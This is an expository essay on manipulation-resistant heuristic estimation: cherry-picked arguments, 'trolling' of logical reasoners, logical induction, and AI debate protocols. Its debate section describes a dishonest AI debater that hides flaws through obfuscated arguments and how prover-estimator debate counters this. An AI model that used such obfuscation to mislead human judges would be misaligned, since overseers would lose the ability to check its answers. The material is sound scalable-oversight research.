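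Christiano and colleagues believe that ridge regression, which penalises large weights, would remove the dependence on σ, but that the merged estimate would not always be self-accurate. They leave open whether some other polynomial-time method can handle every case.

### Three estimates of a permanent

The other test problem is the permanent, this time for matrices that need not be positive semidefinite. A proof available by 2024 shows that, even in the positive semidefinite case, approximating the permanent to within a certain exponentially large factor is NP-hard.

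They use three predictors for an n × n matrix, each based on a different presumption of independence:

- the row sum estimate, which is n! times the product of the row averages;
- the column sum estimate, which is n! times the product of the column averages;
- the matrix sum estimate, which is n! times the nth power of the average of all the entries.

If the entries are independent and standard normal, regression on these three predictors gives an accurate estimator that is easy to compute. But it can return a negative number for a matrix with no negative entries, whose permanent can't be negative. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a matrix of odd size with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The row and column estimates are 0, and the matrix sum estimate is positive but has a negative weight in the regression, so the combined estimate is negative.

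The same thing happens when every entry is positive. For 3 × 3 matrices, the regression weights come out at about 0.872 for the row and column estimates and −0.298 for the matrix sum. Take a matrix with 10 in one corner and 0.1 in the other eight places. Its permanent is 0.204. The row averages are 3.4, 0.1 and 0.1, so the row sum estimate is

6 × 3.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.204,

which is exactly right, and so is the column sum estimate. The average of all nine entries is 1.2, so the matrix sum estimate is 6 × 1.2³, or about 10.37. Regression combines two correct estimates and a bad one into

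0.872 × (0.204 + 0.204) − 0.298 × 10.37 ≈ −2.73.

The estimator is still accurate over the distribution. Only one random 3 × 3 matrix in 512 has only positive entries, and errors on the other matrices can offset the errors on those.

For matrices without negative entries, Christiano and colleagues prefer a different merge:

row sum estimate × column sum estimate / matrix sum estimate.

This estimator starts from the matrix sum estimate, which ignores the rule that the chosen entries must lie in different rows and columns, then multiplies it by one correction for the rows and another for the columns. The result is never negative, but the estimator is neither 1-accurate nor self-accurate. On the matrix above, it gives about 0.004, roughly fifty times too small.

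Most of that error comes from draws that pick the entry 10 more than once. The paper also considers replacing the matrix sum estimate with one that averages only over sets of n different entries, much like its repair for Hamiltonian cycles. For the example matrix, the replacement equals 0.204, which makes the merged estimate exactly right. The paper reports that this version comes closer to self-accuracy over matrices of zeros and ones but doesn't reach it.

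A programmer could make the regression give the desired result by having the estimator return a fixed number whenever all the entries are non-negative. With the right constants, this might satisfy every accuracy condition. Christiano and colleagues reject this approach because the estimator would use none of the three arguments in exactly the cases where it needed to combine them.

### Why the authors reject accuracy

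Christiano and colleagues conclude from these results that the approach is unlikely to succeed. Exact accuracy seems unachievable even for a simple problem with two simple arguments. Accuracy is also a condition on sums, so it is poorly suited to estimates that multiply corrections together, as many heuristic arguments do.

They consider the choice of distribution perhaps the greatest limitation. The weights of 0.872 and −0.298 come from assuming normally distributed entries, and a different distribution would give different weights. A heuristic estimate is supposed to depend on a state of knowledge about one particular quantity, but nothing about that quantity determines which population it belongs to. The choice is also a problem for anyone facing an adversary, because an average over D gives little information about a single problem that somebody else has picked.

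In its summary of the paper, the Alignment Research Center states plainly that it rejects accuracy as a formal version of the principle. The paper also considers a rule from Neyman's thesis under which an estimate based on known arguments acts as a constant:

G( G(X | Π′) · Y | Π ) = G(X | Π′) · G(Y | Π), for Π′ contained in Π.

This rule also involves the estimator's estimates of its own output, so it probably shares the weaknesses of iterated estimation. The paper still holds that a good estimator should satisfy some version of the principle, but it has no satisfactory version to offer.

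### A selector who looks at two digits

Even a satisfactory version of iterated estimation would not stop cherry-picking, because it concerns sets of arguments fixed in advance, while a selector chooses which arguments to submit after seeing the results. Christiano and colleagues don't work through such a case, but a short calculation shows the effect.

Suppose a selector privately calculates two of the twenty digits and submits a proof of only the larger one. Treat the digits as independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, as the default estimate of 90 does. Both digits are below k with probability (k/10)², so the larger is at least k with probability 1 − k²/100. Adding these probabilities for k from 1 to 9 gives the average of the larger digit:

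9 − (1 + 4 + 9 + … + 81)/100 = 9 − 2.85 = 6.15.

The other nineteen digits keep their default, so the average estimate is

6.15 + 19 × 4.5 = 91.65.

The true sum still averages 90. The estimate averages 1.65 more because the estimator counts the withheld digit as 4.5, but that digit is the smaller of two random digits and averages only 2.85.

The estimator satisfies iterated estimation throughout. Let πₐ and π_b be the proofs of the two digits. Given no arguments, it estimates both G(Y | πₐ) and G(Y | π_b) to be 90. But the selector always produces the larger of the two, and iterated estimation doesn't require the larger to average 90. A good estimator would estimate that maximum to be 91.65.

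The bias arises because the selector can look at a digit and then withhold it. Suppose somebody has to submit every digit they calculate, but can stop when they like the result. They submit one digit, stop if it is 5 or more, and otherwise submit a second. Half the time they stop after the first digit, with an average estimate of 92.5. The other half of the time, the first digit averages 2 and the second 4.5, so the estimate averages 87.5. The overall average is still 90, and it stays at 90 under any rule that uses only the digits already submitted to decide which to calculate next and when to stop. Requiring every calculated digit to be submitted therefore prevents the bias, but only if there is some way to know that the submitter has kept nothing back.

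Repeating the private comparison increases the bias. If the selector divides the twenty digits into ten pairs and proves the larger digit in each, the average estimate rises by 16.5 to 106.5. When the actual digits are paired in order, the larger ones add up to 53, so the estimate is 98, compared with a default of 90 and a true sum of 78.

Error orthogonality doesn't prevent this cherry-picking either. When the selector submits πₐ, we can infer that the other digit is no larger, which predicts the estimator's error. But that inference depends on π_b, which isn't in Π, and error orthogonality applies only to estimates based on arguments in Π. The table's last row shows the same kind of exception.

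Accuracy doesn't prevent cherry-picking either, even though an argument there includes the full record of a program's run. If the program compared two digits, the record would contain both, so the selector compares them beforehand and submits a program that calculates only the winner.

### Errors that no efficient test can predict

An accuracy condition tests the estimator's errors against a chosen list of predictors. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) sets a stricter standard by testing the errors against every efficient algorithm.

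Kosoy begins with a bet on a car's number plate. A friend offers 10 to 1 that 7614829 is composite. You can't factor the number in your head, but you can see that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. Correcting the prime number theorem's 1/ln N for this gives about a 24% chance that it is prime. (Kosoy rounds along the way and gets 22%.) The bet looks good, but the number is 271 × 28,099. You had all the information needed to settle the question and were uncertain only because you couldn't do the computation.

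To make this precise, Kosoy considers questions x drawn from a distribution, each with a true numerical answer f(x). An estimator P that runs in polynomial time is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time algorithm Q,

E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + ε,

where ε becomes very small as the questions get larger. P may still make large errors, as long as no efficient algorithm does noticeably better.

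No efficient test can predict much about the errors of an optimal estimator P. Let S be any efficient test that takes the question and P's answer and returns a number between −1 and 1, and let c be the average of (P − f) · S. Replacing P with P − cS would lower the mean squared error by at least c². Since no efficient algorithm can improve on P by more than ε, c can be no larger in size than √ε. If ε is 0.0001, for example, c is at most 0.01 in size for every efficient test. Kosoy proves a general version of this result and its converse, that an estimator is optimal if its errors pass all such tests.

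Calibration also follows, under some further conditions. If the questions for which P returns a probability between 0.7 and 0.8 make up a share α of the distribution, then the proportion of them with the answer "yes" lies between 0.7 and 0.8, give or take √(ε/α). This margin is wider for rarer groups of questions. With ε = 0.0001 and α = 0.01, it is 0.1.

The best possible estimator may be very uninformative. Choose two random bit strings x and y of the same length, and publish y together with f(x), where f is a one-to-one one-way function (easy to compute but hard to reverse). The estimator must estimate whether the number of positions where both x and y have a 1 is odd. Because f is one-to-one, the published data determine the answer. Yet Kosoy shows that always returning 1/2 is optimal, because anything noticeably better would contradict a standard result in cryptography.

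Kosoy proves that an optimal estimator exists for every problem if the algorithm may use a short string of precomputed advice for each problem size and if one accepts a suitable notion of "small" for ε. The advice is the best short program for each problem size, which may be impossible to compute. Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. A more practical construction works when one can efficiently generate sample questions along with estimates of their answers that are right on average. It runs every short program on the samples and uses the program with the lowest squared error.

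Kosoy's estimator P takes only a question, so there are no arguments to cherry-pick. Someone can still choose which questions it is given, but the theory limits the effect. Under mild conditions, if an efficient rule picks out a fraction α of the questions, P remains optimal on them with ε replaced by ε/α. A rule that selects one question in a hundred can therefore make the excess error at most a hundred times larger. The estimator also depends on a distribution, which was Christiano and colleagues' main complaint about accuracy.

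That protection covers only rules that use the question alone. In the one-way function example, the person who writes the questions knows x, so they can publish only the pairs for which the answer is "yes". The estimator still returns 1/2 for every published question, and no efficient test of those questions would reveal the selection.

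## Comparing with reasoners that assign probabilities to logical sentences

Before anyone proposed heuristic estimators, researchers had found a form of cherry-picking in programs that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences. These programs revise their probabilities when given new theorems, so an adversary who chooses which theorems they get, and when, has much the same power as the selector of digits.

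*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why ordinary probability theory doesn't cover such programs. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so the laws of probability require it to be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect reasoner would therefore be certain about every digit of π. A program with limited time can't be, so it needs a rule for revising its probabilities as it learns more. The obvious choice is Bayes' rule, under which a proof of t changes the probability of x from P(x) to P(x | t).

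### How to troll a mathematician

Abram Demski shows in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that Bayes' rule gives a great deal of control to whoever chooses the theorems. The simplest version of his result, which he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, concerns sentences of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It makes four assumptions:

- A program can compute every probability P(x).
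- The probabilities obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not", so that P(x) and P(not x) add up to 1, for example.
- No theorem has a probability of 0.
- When the program sees a proof, it updates by Bayes' rule.

Demski uses "troll" to mean a person who picks theorems in order to mislead a program that assigns probabilities to logical sentences. If the program gives a sentence x a probability P(x) strictly between 0 and 1, a troll can push P(x) as close to 0 or 1 as they like without telling the program anything false.

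For example, let x be the twin prime conjecture, and suppose the program gives it a probability of 1/2. The troll works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Suppose it is odd, and call this fact t. The program hasn't done the calculation, so it gives t a probability of 1/2 whether or not x is true. The troll now submits a proof of "if x, then t". This is a theorem, because a true statement follows from anything. The proof rules out only the case where x is true and t is false.

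| Case | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| x and t | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| x and not t | 1/4 | 0 |
| not x and t | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| not x and not t | 1/4 | 1/3 |

An unrelated digit of π has lowered the probability of the twin prime conjecture from 1/2 to 1/3, which changes its odds from 1:1 to 1:2. The program now assigns probability 1 to t if x is true, so the troll needs a new fact for the next step. Each new theorem of this kind halves the odds again, which takes the probability to 1/5, then 1/9, and after ten theorems in total to 1/1,025. To raise the probability, the troll proves theorems of the form "if not x, then t", which halve the odds of "not x". Twenty of these take the probability from 1/1,025 to 1,024/1,025.

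A program can't avoid this by computing more digits of π, because the troll only needs some theorem t for which P(t | x) is at most 1/2, and Demski proves that there always is one. Suppose every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given x. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2. A program could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by computing one probability, but logicians have proved that no program can do this for Peano arithmetic.

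The earlier trick that made 91 look prime under the Cramér model was a single step of this kind. A random set very rarely matches the primes from 3 to 20, so the theorem multiplied the odds by more than 100,000 instead of doubling them. Demski's result shows that every program meeting his four assumptions has similar weaknesses, so the problem is not only that the Cramér model is crude.

In the π example, an honest party can reverse the troll's effect by proving t on its own. This also rules out the case where x and t are both false, so the probability of x returns to 1/2. A person reading the troll's proof would notice that it never uses x, but the program updates only on the conclusion. The honest party therefore has to prove each such t separately, while the troll can keep finding new ones.

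### Swings without end

Demski's main theorem concerns a slightly different program, which updates on the fact that t is provable instead of on t itself. He shows how a troll can insert extra theorems into any sequence of theorems. At the nth stage, the troll takes the first n suitable sentences that are still open, lowers the odds of each by a factor of at least 2^n, and then raises them again. The probabilities of some undecidable sentences keep swinging arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, much as the estimate for the clipped series did. Since the troll only adds theorems, this happens even if an honest party ensures that every theorem eventually arrives.

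The swings in a sentence's probability end once somebody proves or refutes it, but until then the program can be arbitrarily wrong about it. Demski worried less about hostile outsiders than about programs that "troll" themselves, because any program has to select the order in which it processes proofs, and that order might be misleading without anyone intending it.

In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he later called the logical framework behind his main theorem a highly questionable model of bounded rationality. The simpler version with Bayes' rule doesn't depend on that framework.

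He had also hoped, without much confidence, that some program might resist any troll with less computing power than its own. But his later post, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, sketches a result suggesting that trolling is fairly easy. A weak troll may be unable to find theorems that halve the odds, but many theorems with smaller effects would be enough. If each theorem lowers the odds by just 1%, then 69 theorems have the same effect as one halving, and about 1,380 have the same effect as the twenty halvings used above.

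### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

Sam Eisenstat got around the problem by changing what the program conditions on, while keeping Bayes' rule. Demski describes the approach in *An Untrollable Mathematician*.

Every sentence x has a positive weight μ(x), and the weights add up to 1. Sentences are drawn at random according to these weights, except that any sentence contradicting earlier ones under the rules for "and", "or" and "not" is discarded. The prior probability of x is the chance that x appears somewhere in this endless sequence. Demski had proposed a similar prior. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the sequence as the order in which theorems arrive. If the fifth theorem to arrive is t, the program conditions on t being the fifth sentence in the sequence, which is more specific than t being true.

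This limits the troll because, whatever has arrived so far, the next sentence in the sequence could be x. As long as the earlier sentences don't rule x out, the chance of this is at least μ(x), since discarding other sentences can only increase it. The same reasoning applies to "not x". Until somebody settles x, its probability therefore satisfies

μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(not x).

If both weights are 0.01, for example, no order of theorems can push the probability below 0.01 or above 0.99.

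We can see the difference by repeating the troll's first step. To keep the calculation short, count only the draws of x, "not x", t and "not t", and give these four equal weight. After the troll has proved "if x, then t", each of the four has a 1/4 chance of coming next. If x comes next, it is settled as true. If "not x" or "not t" comes next, x is false. If t comes next, x and "not x" remain equally likely. The probability of x is therefore

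1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/8,

compared with 1/3 under the ordinary update. The theorem still moves the program in the direction the troll wants, and further theorems would move it more, but never below the chance that x comes next.

The probabilities also converge, even for sentences that nobody ever settles. To decide x, the program almost always needs only a large but finite collection of sentences. These have finitely many combinations of truth values, so arriving theorems can rule out combinations only finitely many times, and after that they have little effect on the probability of x. The limit depends on which theorems eventually arrive but not on their order, so a troll can't change it by delaying a theorem, but may change it by withholding one forever.

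The bounds are often too wide to be useful. There are infinitely many sentences, so most must have tiny weights. If a sentence that takes 100 bits to write has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, its probability can fall below one in 10²⁹ and still satisfy the bound. The program's designer also fixes the weights before seeing any evidence about x.

The prior also lacks much of what we would want from a mathematical reasoner. Earlier sentences affect later draws only by contradicting some of them, so the program has no general rule that makes the next case of a pattern likely after a thousand cases have been proved. The prior has no default like the presumption of independence either, so its initial probability for the twin prime conjecture depends on the weights of sentences rather than on how common primes are.

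### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a program's probabilities as prices in a market that opens every day, instead of using Bayes' rule. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the program gives the sentence a probability of 0.75, anyone can buy or sell a share for 75 cents. A separate deductive process publishes theorems over time. For instance, by day n it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

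A trader is a strategy for buying and selling based on the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if a program can produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Traders often hold shares in unsettled sentences, so their holdings are valued under every assignment of truth values that the published theorems haven't ruled out. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible profits grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

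This differs from what "exploitable" means for a heuristic estimator. The trader only looks for ways to profit from the prices, without choosing the theorems or trying to move the prices.

Still, the ban on unlimited profits prevents endless trolling. Suppose the price of x kept swinging between 10 cents and 90 cents. A trader could repeatedly buy one share at 10 cents and sell it at 90 cents, risking only 10 cents at the start and making 80 cents per swing. If the swings never stopped, its profit would have no limit. The same argument works for any other pair of prices, so the price of each sentence must eventually settle.

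This holds for any order of theorems that a program can generate, however unhelpful the order is. Demski's theorem doesn't apply because a logical inductor doesn't update by Bayes' rule.

To set prices that no efficient trader can exploit, Garrabrant and colleagues require a trader's orders to change continuously with the price. Without this requirement, a trader could exploit any price for a sentence such as "this sentence is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents". The trader would buy at any price below 50 cents, where the sentence is true, and sell at any other price, where it is false. With continuous orders, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into a single "supertrader" each day and looks for prices at which the supertrader has no reason to trade.

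### Why the guarantee says little about today

A logical inductor rules out unlimited profits but allows finite ones. The trader in the example makes $8 if a troll swings the price of x ten times and $8,000 if the troll swings it ten thousand times, and the criterion allows both. The swings must eventually stop, but the criterion sets no limit on when, and a user who looks at the price today can't tell whether another swing is coming.

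A market could still be a logical inductor if its first million days of prices were replaced with nonsense, because no trader could make more than a finite profit from those days. The criterion therefore puts no limit on the error in any particular price on a given day.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. They say the good properties they prove hold only in the limit, or asymptotically with poor bounds on how long they take. For example, if the digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to give about 10% probability to "the nth digit is a 7" when n is large, but it may still give a very different probability for the 87,653rd digit.

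### What each reasoner protects

We can compare the three reasoners with a heuristic estimator by what the adversary controls and what limits the damage. The last row describes what a heuristic estimator is supposed to do, since nobody has built one that does it.

| Reasoner | What the adversary controls | What is bounded | Response to a new argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demski's Bayesian program | Which theorems arrive, and when | Nothing, beyond the limits of 0 and 1 | Immediate, but only to the statement proved |
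| Eisenstat's prior | Which theorems arrive, and when | The probability of each unsettled sentence, at all times | Immediate, but only to the statement proved |
| Logical inductor | The order of theorems, if a program can generate it | The profit of every efficient trader, over all time | Gradual, as the market learns which arguments predict well |
| Heuristic estimator | Which arguments are in Π | The distance from a good estimate, once Π contains the right argument | Immediate, to the content of the argument |

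Demski's program has the most in common with a heuristic estimator. Its probabilities depend only on the set of theorems it has received, so they fit the notation G(x | Π), and repeating or reordering the theorems makes no difference. A designer could build an estimator by choosing a joint distribution over sentences and conditioning it on whatever someone proves. Demski's result shows that, under his assumptions, such an estimator would be exploitable for every sentence whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1, however sensible the distribution. The result doesn't cover heuristic estimators that respond to arguments in ways other than conditioning.

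Eisenstat's prior also fits the notation, because the later draws depend only on which sentences have arrived. Unlike a logical inductor, it gives a guarantee on every day, but the guarantee is usually very weak. A logical inductor can make much better predictions in the long run, but someone who chooses the theorems might still have moved today's price a long way. So even when no trader can exploit a logical inductor, it can still be exploitable in the sense that matters for a single estimate.

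### Why logical induction is not the estimator ARC wants

Christiano and colleagues (2022) discuss logical induction and conclude that it serves a different purpose from a heuristic estimator. It mainly captures inductive reasoning, in which a program learns to predict the next case of a pattern from earlier cases. A logical inductor given the heuristic argument for twin primes would not automatically raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture. It would first need evidence that arguments of this kind tend to make good predictions.

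Christiano and colleagues say that human mathematicians are in the same position. We trust these arguments partly because they have often worked, and we would like to know why they work. A logical inductor might eventually come to trust them too, but it wouldn't supply the rule for judging an argument by its content. Similarly, a neural network trained to predict which mathematical statements are true might become a good heuristic estimator, but Christiano and colleagues want to understand what it learns, not just how to train it. They think work on inductive reasoning may still help set standards for a heuristic estimator.

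Learning from a track record could also be a weakness when an adversary supplies the arguments. A troll could submit honest arguments until the program trusted its submissions, then submit a misleading one. A logical inductor would limit how much a trader could gain by repeating such tricks, but a user may need to rely on the one estimate that the troll was waiting to distort.

Christiano and colleagues also question non-dogmatism, a principle that logical inductors follow. It says that a reasoner should never give a sentence a probability of 0 without a disproof. Eisenstat's lower bound is an example, because it reserves some probability for x regardless of the other evidence. Christiano and colleagues ask whether a sentence should have some chance of being true "just because". Their own estimate for the twin prime conjecture is 1, which leaves no chance that it is false.

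Christiano and colleagues propose a different safeguard, which they call soundness. If someone submits arguments that push a sound estimator's estimate for a true sentence towards 0, there must always be further arguments that bring it back above some fixed positive level. A non-dogmatic reasoner can meet this condition trivially, by never going to 0. Christiano and colleagues are interested in estimators that can go to 0 but for which every true sentence has a real explanation that would bring the estimate back.

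They also suggest how high that level should be. There are at most 2ᵏ sentences shorter than k bits. If an estimator is well calibrated and gives some of these a probability below 2⁻ᵏ even after all the arguments are in, we should expect at most one of them to be true. They therefore expect a good estimator to give every true sentence φ, once someone has answered the arguments against it, a probability above

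ε × 2^(−|φ|),

where |φ| is the sentence's length in bits and ε is a small constant. This is about the same size as Eisenstat's lower bound if his weights halve with each extra bit. But Eisenstat's program stays above its bound without any help, while a heuristic estimator gets back above this level only if somebody finds the right argument and submits it.

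## Choosing a safeguard: opposing arguers, models of selection, and penalties

A misleading selection of facts stops misleading the estimator once someone submits the facts it leaves out, so an obvious safeguard is to appoint an opponent who gains by finding them. Suppose one person wants a high estimate of the digit sum, another wants a low one, and both have worked out all twenty digits. One submits the nine digits above 4.5 and the other submits the remaining eleven. Neither person tried to be fair, but the estimator now has every digit and returns the true value, 78.

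*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, 1986) studies the same effect in economics. It considers people with a stake in a decision who can withhold evidence but can't forge it. If these people are well informed and their interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can lead even a naive decision-maker to the right decision, because one of them gains by revealing more whenever the decision is about to go wrong. This works for the twenty digits because both sides can disclose everything that matters, but nobody can do that for the quantities heuristic estimators are meant to estimate.

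### A debate that never settles

Christiano and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong in their 2022 paper. They use the earlier infinite series Y, whose terms are f(x)/xˢ with s between 1/2 and 1, but now each f(x) is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. These values still average 0, and Y is finite with probability 1. Two debaters take turns, one trying to raise the estimate and the other to lower it. Each debater calculates one term per turn, and all the calculations have the same length, so the rules look fair.

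Both debaters do best to begin with their largest terms, which are the ones with the smallest x. One integer in three has the value 2, so the high side's kth term is near x = 3k. Two in three have the value −1, so the low side's kth term is near x = 3k/2. Round k therefore changes the estimate by about

2/(3k)ˢ − 1/(3k/2)ˢ = (2 − 2ˢ)/3ˢ × 1/kˢ.

Since s < 1, we have 2ˢ < 2, so the factor (2 − 2ˢ)/3ˢ is positive. The sum of 1/kˢ over all rounds is infinite, so the estimate goes to infinity, whatever the true value of Y.

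The estimate is wrong because the two debaters go through the integers at different speeds. After n rounds, the low side has submitted every −1 up to about 3n/2, and the high side has submitted every 2 up to about 3n. The estimator has every term up to 3n/2, and that part of the estimate approaches the true Y. The error comes from the 2s between 3n/2 and 3n, because the low side has not yet submitted the −1s in that range. When s = 2/3, the error is about 0.6 × n^(1/3), which is 6 after a thousand rounds and 60 after a million, while the standard deviation of Y is only about 2.7. Which debater goes last makes almost no difference, because a term submitted in the millionth round is worth about 0.0001.

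Estimates of finite sums go wrong in the same way until the debate is nearly over. For example, a sum of 10,000 equally weighted terms, of which 3,333 are 2 and 6,667 are −1, equals −1. In each round, the high side submits a 2 and the low side submits a −1, so the estimate rises by 1. After 3,333 rounds the estimate is 3,333, about 24 standard deviations too high. The high side then has nothing left to submit, and the low side needs another 3,334 turns to bring the estimate down to −1.

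If the terms were +1 and −1 with equal probability, as in the earlier series, both debaters would advance at the same pace and the estimate would settle on the right answer. Giving the low side two turns for each of the high side's would repair the new example. But whoever sets the rules would have to know that ratio in advance, and there may be no such ratio for arguments more complicated than single terms. A provable bound doesn't help either. Christiano and colleagues note that in a debate over a similar series with clipped totals, the estimate swings back and forth forever.

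### Prover–estimator debate

Researchers who study AI training have developed other forms of debate. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and others proposed having two AI systems argue about an answer that is too hard for a person to check directly. One debater splits the question into subclaims and the opponent picks one to challenge. They repeat this until the claim in dispute is simple enough for a person to judge.

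This design has a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent can't find the false one, even if both know one is false. Barnes reported in 2020 that this happened in experiments. An alternative from 2024 avoids the problem by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument, but this gives up the main benefit of debate, which is that a person only has to look at a small part of the argument.

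*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the debaters' roles. A prover, Alice, splits the question into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. To win, Alice has to point to a mistake in Bob's probabilities. If she has hidden a flaw so well that neither of them can find it, Bob can give her subclaims low probabilities, and she can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

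The paper proves that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, with computing effort comparable to hers. He does this by giving probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, similar to how an optimal estimator in Kosoy's sense withstands every efficient test. Bob can do so only once Alice's strategy is fixed, because the proof constructs his strategy by playing hers repeatedly against itself. The robustness goal for heuristic estimators instead requires the defender to commit first.

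An honest Alice also has a guarantee, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the original claim. She needs only one stable way of splitting the question, but for some true claims there may be none that she can find efficiently. The protocol then rejects her argument, because it can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a loss of usefulness, not safety. Their main theorem originally contained an error because they had defined stability using conditional probabilities. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

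They illustrate the requirement with a large software change. Alice, who wrote the code, can supply many tests. Bob may doubt that any one test is conclusive, but together they make it likely that the code works. An argument that would fail if a single test were slightly less convincing doesn't meet the requirement.

The stability condition appears to exclude the 2022 counterexample. Suppose Alice claims that the first million terms, with s = 2/3, add up to more than 5, and offers one subclaim for each x, saying that f(x) = 2. If Bob gives every subclaim a probability of 1/3, the expected total is 0 and Alice's claim is unlikely. If he raises each probability by one percentage point, the expected total rises by

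0.01 × 3 × (1 + 1/2^(2/3) + 1/3^(2/3) + …) ≈ 8.9,

and her claim becomes likely. Such small changes shouldn't decide the answer, so an argument that goes term by term is unstable and Alice has no guarantee of winning with it, even if her claim is true. The full infinite series seems to be out of reach for another reason. The main results concern yes-or-no questions for which a proof of either answer can be checked within a time limit, with the help of human judgement, and a claim about infinitely many patternless terms need not have one.

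The protocol prevents the simplest form of cherry-picking. Alice has to present all her subclaims before Bob assigns probabilities, so she can't build up a total by showing only the 2s. If she can calculate a term with little computation, so can Bob. But the guarantee against a dishonest Alice is an average over questions drawn from a distribution, so it gives less assurance about a single question that an adversary picked.

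### Whether every misleading argument has an answer

An opponent is useful only if there is something for them to find. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that there always is, for a suitable estimator. This is the soundness property mentioned earlier, which differs from the guarantee of the same name in work on debate. For every true sentence φ, a sound estimator satisfies

inf_Π sup_Π′ G(φ | Π ∪ Π′) > 0.

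The attacker picks arguments Π to minimise the estimate, and the defender then adds arguments Π′ to maximise it. Soundness therefore guarantees that the defender can answer each attack, but not that the attacker will have no further reply.

Requiring only a positive probability is still demanding when the claim is that a property holds for every whole number. If the estimator gives the property even a 1% chance of failing at each number, independently, the probability that it never fails is 0. A sound estimator therefore needs, for every true claim of this kind, an argument that failures become extremely unlikely as the numbers grow. Christiano and colleagues summarise the conjecture as "everything happens for a reason".

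Some estimators are sound for uninteresting reasons. One that always sided with the longest argument would be sound, since the defender can write a longer argument than the attacker's, but useless, since the attacker can then write an even longer one. Another could accept a claim because it had held in many checked cases, without any explanation of why it holds. Christiano and colleagues are therefore interested in soundness only for estimators that reason deductively and have the other properties they want.

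Christiano and colleagues don't expect anyone to prove the conjecture for an interesting estimator, because that would mean ruling out large coincidences. They support it with evidence from the history of mathematics. In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. A heuristic explanation is that primes and their powers, taken together, should be evenly divided between the two remainders. The square of an odd prime always leaves a remainder of 1, so the primes themselves must leave 3 more often. Christiano and colleagues believe that most well-studied regularities now have a heuristic explanation, and that a thorough investigation of a new one would usually find an explanation within months or years. But they also believe that the explanation for Chebyshev's observation took many decades to find. An explanation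 that may take decades to find gives little protection to a user who needs an estimate now.

The best candidate Christiano and colleagues know for a counterexample is the claim that a strong set of axioms, such as the standard axioms of set theory, never leads to a contradiction. There are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost surely would. A sound estimator would need an argument that explains why this doesn't happen. They sketch two possible arguments but think it is too early to judge them.

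They also show that no estimator can make the stronger guarantee that every true sentence has answers that bring its probability back to 1. The argument uses a sentence that says of itself that it lacks this guarantee. If the sentence had the guarantee, it would be false, and its negation would be a true sentence whose probability an attacker could hold at 0.

### Limiting the length of the answer

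For finite problems, soundness is too easy to satisfy. If a circuit returns 1 on every input, the defender can always answer an attack by running the circuit on all the inputs. With 256 input bits that answer has 2²⁵⁶ steps. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a version with a limit on length. There should be a constant δ such that, for every true sentence φ and every attack π⁻, some reply π⁺ satisfies

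|π⁺| − log₂ G(φ | π⁻, π⁺) < |φ| + |π⁻| + δ.

The vertical bars denote length in bits. The left side adds the length of the reply to a measure of how improbable φ still seems afterward, so a longer reply has to leave φ more probable. The limit on this sum grows with the length of the attack. Christiano and colleagues included the attack's length because of cherry-picking, but they don't think this fully solves the problem.

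The sum of 10,000 terms shows why. The sum is −1, so the sentence "the sum is negative" is true. An attacker submits all 3,333 terms equal to 2, which add up to 6,666. The sentence can now be true only if all 6,667 missing terms are −1. The estimator's probability for the sentence therefore falls from near 1/2 to (2/3)^6,667, or about 2^(−3,900).

Naming one of 10,000 terms takes more than 13 bits, so the attack is over 43,000 bits long, and the right side of the inequality is also more than 43,000. With no reply, the left side is only about 3,900, so the condition already holds. An estimator could satisfy it while leaving a true sentence with probability 2^(−3,900), because a long attack raises the limit far more than it lowers the probability.

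### Allowing for how the selector chose

An estimator could also correct for selection without waiting for a reply if it knew how the selector worked. Suppose somebody proves that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, which makes the usual estimate for the digit sum 90.5. Suppose the estimator also knows that this person privately calculated two digits and submitted the larger.

Two digits have 100 equally likely combinations, and the larger is 5 in 11 of them. In one of these both digits are 5. In the other ten the smaller digit is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, each occurring twice. The average of the smaller digit is therefore

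(5 + 2 × (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4)) / 11 = 25/11 ≈ 2.27.

The other eighteen digits keep their default of 4.5, so the estimate becomes

5 + 2.27 + 18 × 4.5 ≈ 88.3.

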